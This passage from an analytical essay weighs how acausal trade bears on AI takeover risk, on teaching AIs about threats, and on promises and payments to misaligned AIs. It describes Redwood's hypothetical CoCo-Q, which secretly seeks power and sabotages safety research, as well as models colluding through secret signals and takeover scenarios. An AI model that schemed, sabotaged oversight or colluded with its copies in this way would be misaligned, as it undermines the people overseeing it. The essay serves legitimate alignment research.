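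One critic, though very uncertain, thought the value of an AI-controlled future was negative on balance, partly out of concern for views that prioritise reducing suffering. A misaligned AI might compete with better civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, and this influence could outweigh anything it did in our own universe. The respondent thought extortion was less important than trade, since carrying out threats wastes resources. The respondent doubted that distant agents would extort more than 5% of usable resources and put the gains from trade at about 10% of our universe's value, but both figures were wild guesses.

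They also disagreed about commitment races. The respondent proposed that once an agent worked out what the right process for making commitments would have been, it could resolve to act as though it had always followed that process. The respondent thought this would probably work, though not obviously. This resolution would not help against an opponent who had already made a reckless commitment and never reconsidered it.

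People who reject acausal trade can still give u a positive value. Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. The AI might spare the rest because it cared about them a little, or because aliens it met in this universe would compensate it for doing so. Acausal trade is another possible reason, so ruling it out lowers the estimated number of survivors, but not to zero.

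To raise u, Nguyen suggests making AIs less "fussy", meaning easier to satisfy. An AI that gains little from each additional galaxy has less reason to fight over the last one. Avoiding spite in AIs would also help. Nguyen worries that a model could learn spite from human ideas of justice, since many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering does no good.

These measures are useful on causal grounds because an uncontrolled AI might meet aliens or have to decide what to do with surviving humans. Acausal reasoning complicates the choice of which preferences to aim for. If an AI cares only about what happens to itself, distant agents can do little to harm it, but they also can't reward it for sparing anyone unless they simulate it. If it cares what happens everywhere, they can offer it rewards but also threaten it. Nguyen's best guess, which has often changed, is that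 influencing worlds where humans lose control matters less than influencing worlds where they keep it.

### Teaching AI systems about threats and distant agents

Developers have ordinary reasons to care how AI systems respond to threats. If a company lets a model manage its money, criminals may try to blackmail the model. Two models negotiating for different companies may each commit to an aggressive demand and end up with no deal. Developers can test for both problems without considering distant agents.

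One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI manages a hospital's computers, and its designers give it a strong desire to protect a worthless file. If it responds to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against the hospital, a blackmailer can threaten the file instead. If negotiations fail and he carries out his threat, the patients are safe. He will accept this arrangement only if the AI convinces him that it is no less likely to give in. Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done.

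Nguyen argues that acausal reasoning makes this kind of work much more important. An AI's actions depend on its beliefs, values and decision theory. Two AIs with the same values might treat distant agents very differently if one followed CDT and the other EDT. Humanity's eventual choice of decision theory may depend on what early AIs believe. And if AIs take over, people can influence how those AIs treat distant agents only before the takeover.

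This doesn't settle what to teach them. Nguyen describes three approaches:

- prepare AIs to reason well about difficult philosophical questions in general
- improve their reasoning about particular subjects, such as decision theory
- steer them directly towards particular answers

Nguyen expects the general approach to achieve the most if it works, but also to be the hardest technically. Steering is the easiest and might serve as a last resort. Since nobody knows which decision theory is correct, or whether there is a correct one, Nguyen would rather make AIs more competent than push them towards a particular view.

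An AI may also need to know when not to learn something. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and an even chance of losing it, and they consider agreeing to share whatever is left. If Alice finds out beforehand whether she will lose her money, she will agree only if she will. If Bob knows she has found out, he will refuse. In everyday life, Alice might profit by hiding from Bob that she knows. Nguyen thinks this would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, so an AI that learned as much as possible as quickly as possible might make valuable agreements impossible. Nguyen finds it somewhat plausible that an updateless agent could escape the problem by ignoring what it had learned, but would not rely on it.

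A developer concerned about takeover has a reason to be wary of this advice. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers how a misaligned AI that is too weak to seize power might still pursue its goals. The AI could help a more powerful successor in the hope of a reward, or cooperate with similar AIs as ECL recommends. Redwood expects most such AIs to find it easier to deal with humans, because humans already exist and can discuss terms, while ECL depends on controversial philosophical assumptions. Training a model to accept those assumptions could make human offers less attractive to it. Nguyen acknowledges that exposing AIs to these ideas could make them harder to control, but tends to think that more acausal cooperation would be beneficial whether or not humans remain in charge.

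Acausal reasoning could therefore reverse the advice on whether an AI should cooperate with agents that reason like itself. Someone who cares only about keeping control may prefer a model that treats its copies as strangers, while someone who thinks ECL matters a great deal may want the model to cooperate with them. Both can still support research into how models reason and how training changes that reasoning. The experiment that moved Kimi towards CDT suggests that developers may already be influencing how models reason without intending to.

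### Should people announce rewards for AIs now?

Matolcsi says his main reason for writing *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was to give a future AI evidence that some humans sincerely intended to reward AIs that spared humanity. If an AI takes over and finds the post, it may infer that other civilisations like ours make the same commitment, and that it could be in one of their simulations.

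If the AI reads Matolcsi's post and spares Earth as a result, the post caused it to do so. A causal decision theorist could therefore write the same post. But she would have no causal reason to honour its promise once humanity had kept control of its AI, and a clever AI would know this. Making the promise is evidence that a civilisation will honour it only if civilisations that will honour it are more likely to make it than those that won't.

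For example, suppose the AI starts out 10% confident that civilisations that succeed at alignment pay. If 60% of those that pay announce beforehand that they will, and 30% of those that don't pay make the same announcement, then finding an announcement raises the AI's confidence to about 18%. If alignment succeeds in a fifth of worlds, the payment promised in return for one planet would then have to be more than about 22 planets, instead of 40. If 55% of the civilisations that don't pay make the announcement, the AI's confidence rises only to about 11%. An AI that has read most of what humans have written may also have better evidence than a promise, such as how people treated earlier AIs once they no longer needed them.

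A promise only to consider the idea is weaker evidence, but people can keep it even if they later discover a serious problem with acausal trade. Breaking a firm promise could also damage trust in more ordinary agreements. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a sample policy for an imaginary AI company, handles the same difficulty by separating intentions from commitments. The company says it intends to compensate AIs harmed by helping it, but makes no firm commitment until it has worked out the details. Meanwhile, it keeps the data it would need to compensate them.

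A similar approach seems sensible for payments to simulated AIs. People could record that they take the proposal seriously, explain what might change their minds, and leave the decision to successors who understand the proposal better. A specific promise is easier to justify when an AI in our own world can help people now. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can complete and verify soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on what humans do decades later.

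### Keeping promises to AIs

Causal reasoning can strongly support keeping such promises. Redwood Research imagines an AI company in March 2028 whose model, CoCo-Q, has automated software engineering. CoCo-Q secretly wants power but knows it is too weak to take it, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable misaligned model, and this eventually leads to a takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented it.

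CoCo-Q could show that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging research, and reveal security flaws or the secret signals that models use to collude. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation representing CoCo-Q's interests. The company would train the model on documents about the deal so that other copies knew about it. As people confirmed that CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal, it could spend some of the money on anything harmless, such as computing time to reflect on its values. The foundation would probably invest most of the money until society had stabilised and people had better tools for checking the records.

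CoCo-Q might accept because it expects newer models to replace it soon and can't count on them to share its goals. Suppose it has a 1% chance of eventually controlling the future and values resources in proportion to their amount. If humans offer it a share x of the future, keep control with probability 0.8, and then pay with probability t, it does better by accepting when:

- x × t × 0.8 > 0.01

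If the AI thinks humans are 50% likely to give it the share they promise, it needs a promise of more than 2.5% of the future. At 90% the threshold is about 1.4%, and at 5% it is 25%. Being trustworthy therefore lets humans promise much less. An AI that wanted only a modest amount, such as a data centre to run copies of itself, would be far easier to satisfy.

Trust is hard to establish because AIs are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract themselves. Redwood therefore proposes a foundation whose trustees would be legally bound, as far as possible, to act for the AI. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Early payments for help that people can check immediately would build a record that later models could learn about. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because if it admits that it is misaligned, the company remembers and may use the information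 against it, while the AI may forget the conversation. Redwood thinks companies should promise to compensate the AI for this risk.

An AI may also be unable to prove that it is misaligned, as a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out. Sceptics might dismiss its confession, making the deal less useful, so the commenter suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. A deal also requires that the AI want something, which Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* connects with the debate over AI welfare, since it is hard to discuss deals without treating the AI as a creature with preferences.

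Humans also make it hard for AIs to believe them. Researchers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model that receives a generous offer may reasonably suspect another test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies never deceive an AI about a deal. He also proposes that they choose a piece of text, an "honesty string", and tell only the truth whenever it appears, and that they compensate AIs that harm their own interests by helping humans, especially if someone deceived them into it.

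Researchers could continue most of their tests by leaving out the honesty string. The company would block outsiders from entering it and train its models not to trust imitations. Compensation covers some cases where honesty fails. If an AI accepts a fake offer and is worse off for it, people can later work out what it lost and pay. But *Being honest with AIs* acknowledges that compensation would probably need an upper limit, because no company could fully repay an AI that had given up an 80% chance of taking over the world. One commenter adds that when the stakes are high enough, good faith is not enough without a contract that has "real bite".

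Forethought turns these ideas into rules for a company. Only designated staff could use the honesty tags, the company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The company would keep the weights of every model it deployed, unless the model asked it not to, and would encourage whistleblowers. It could still put false statements between the tags in some training data, and in tests of models it had taught not to trust the tags. Forethought notes that no laws prevent people from defrauding AI systems, so much of the protection would have to come from these rules. Anthropic has committed to storing model weights, which would at least make later compensation possible.

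None of these measures requires an acausal premise. The foundation relies on law, the quarterly reports rely on public scrutiny, and the early payments rely on reputation. An AI can learn about all three from its training data or from the people it deals with, and a causal decision theorist who wants the AI's help has good reason to provide them.

Reputation becomes a weaker reason to pay, however, just when the largest payments fall due, because by then humanity may never need another misaligned AI's help. The trustees might still have a legal duty to pay, and many people would think it wrong to cheat an AI that had helped save them. If neither reason were enough, acausal incentives might determine whether the trustees paid.

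Redwood briefly mentions such an incentive. A civilisation that breaks its promises might stop resembling the ones that keep theirs, which would then be less willing to trade with it through ECL. A reader objected that breaking a promise is evidence that civilisations that reason alike break theirs too, so a civilisation can't choose to separate itself from them. This evidence would be bad news only if widespread honesty made early AIs more willing to trade, which the reader was unsure about. In some universes, early AIs may share our values while agents with different values hold power. That could be a reason to treat our own early AIs well, but the reader pointed out that this reason would apply whether or not they had cooperated, so it doesn't specifically support paying them for help.

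Nguyen suggests another possibility, which is that some distant agents may care a great deal about how we treat the AIs we train. Cooperating with those agents would favour kindness towards AIs even if nobody had promised them anything. On either argument, the acausal reason supports what a company should already do if it wants AIs to trust it. Of the five decisions, keeping promises to AIs therefore depends least on whether acausal incentives are real:

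| Decision | Causal advice | What acausal reasoning adds | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast to build advanced AI | Go slower if the gain in safety is greater than what people lose by waiting | A chance that a hostile AI spares Earth weakens the case for delay; the need to prepare for distant agents strengthens it | Shifts in degree; may flip in close cases for people who care mainly about those now alive |
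| Preventing a takeover or improving what follows | Give most weight to prevention if a future under AI control is worth little | Trade could make that future better, and extortion could make it worse | Shifts in either direction; flips only if AI control is about as good as human control |
| Teaching AIs about threats and distant agents | Make AIs hard to exploit and unlikely to collude | How they reason could affect agents far beyond Earth | Becomes more important; may flip on whether AIs should cooperate with similar agents |
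| Announcing rewards now | Announce limited rewards for help that people can verify | Gives a reason to pay simulated AIs, and so makes announcements more credible | Flips on whether to pay simulated AIs; still favours caution about firm promises |
| Keeping promises to AIs | Keep them, with support from law, audits and early payments | Possibly a further reason to pay once reputation no longer matters | Stays the same, except perhaps for the final payments |
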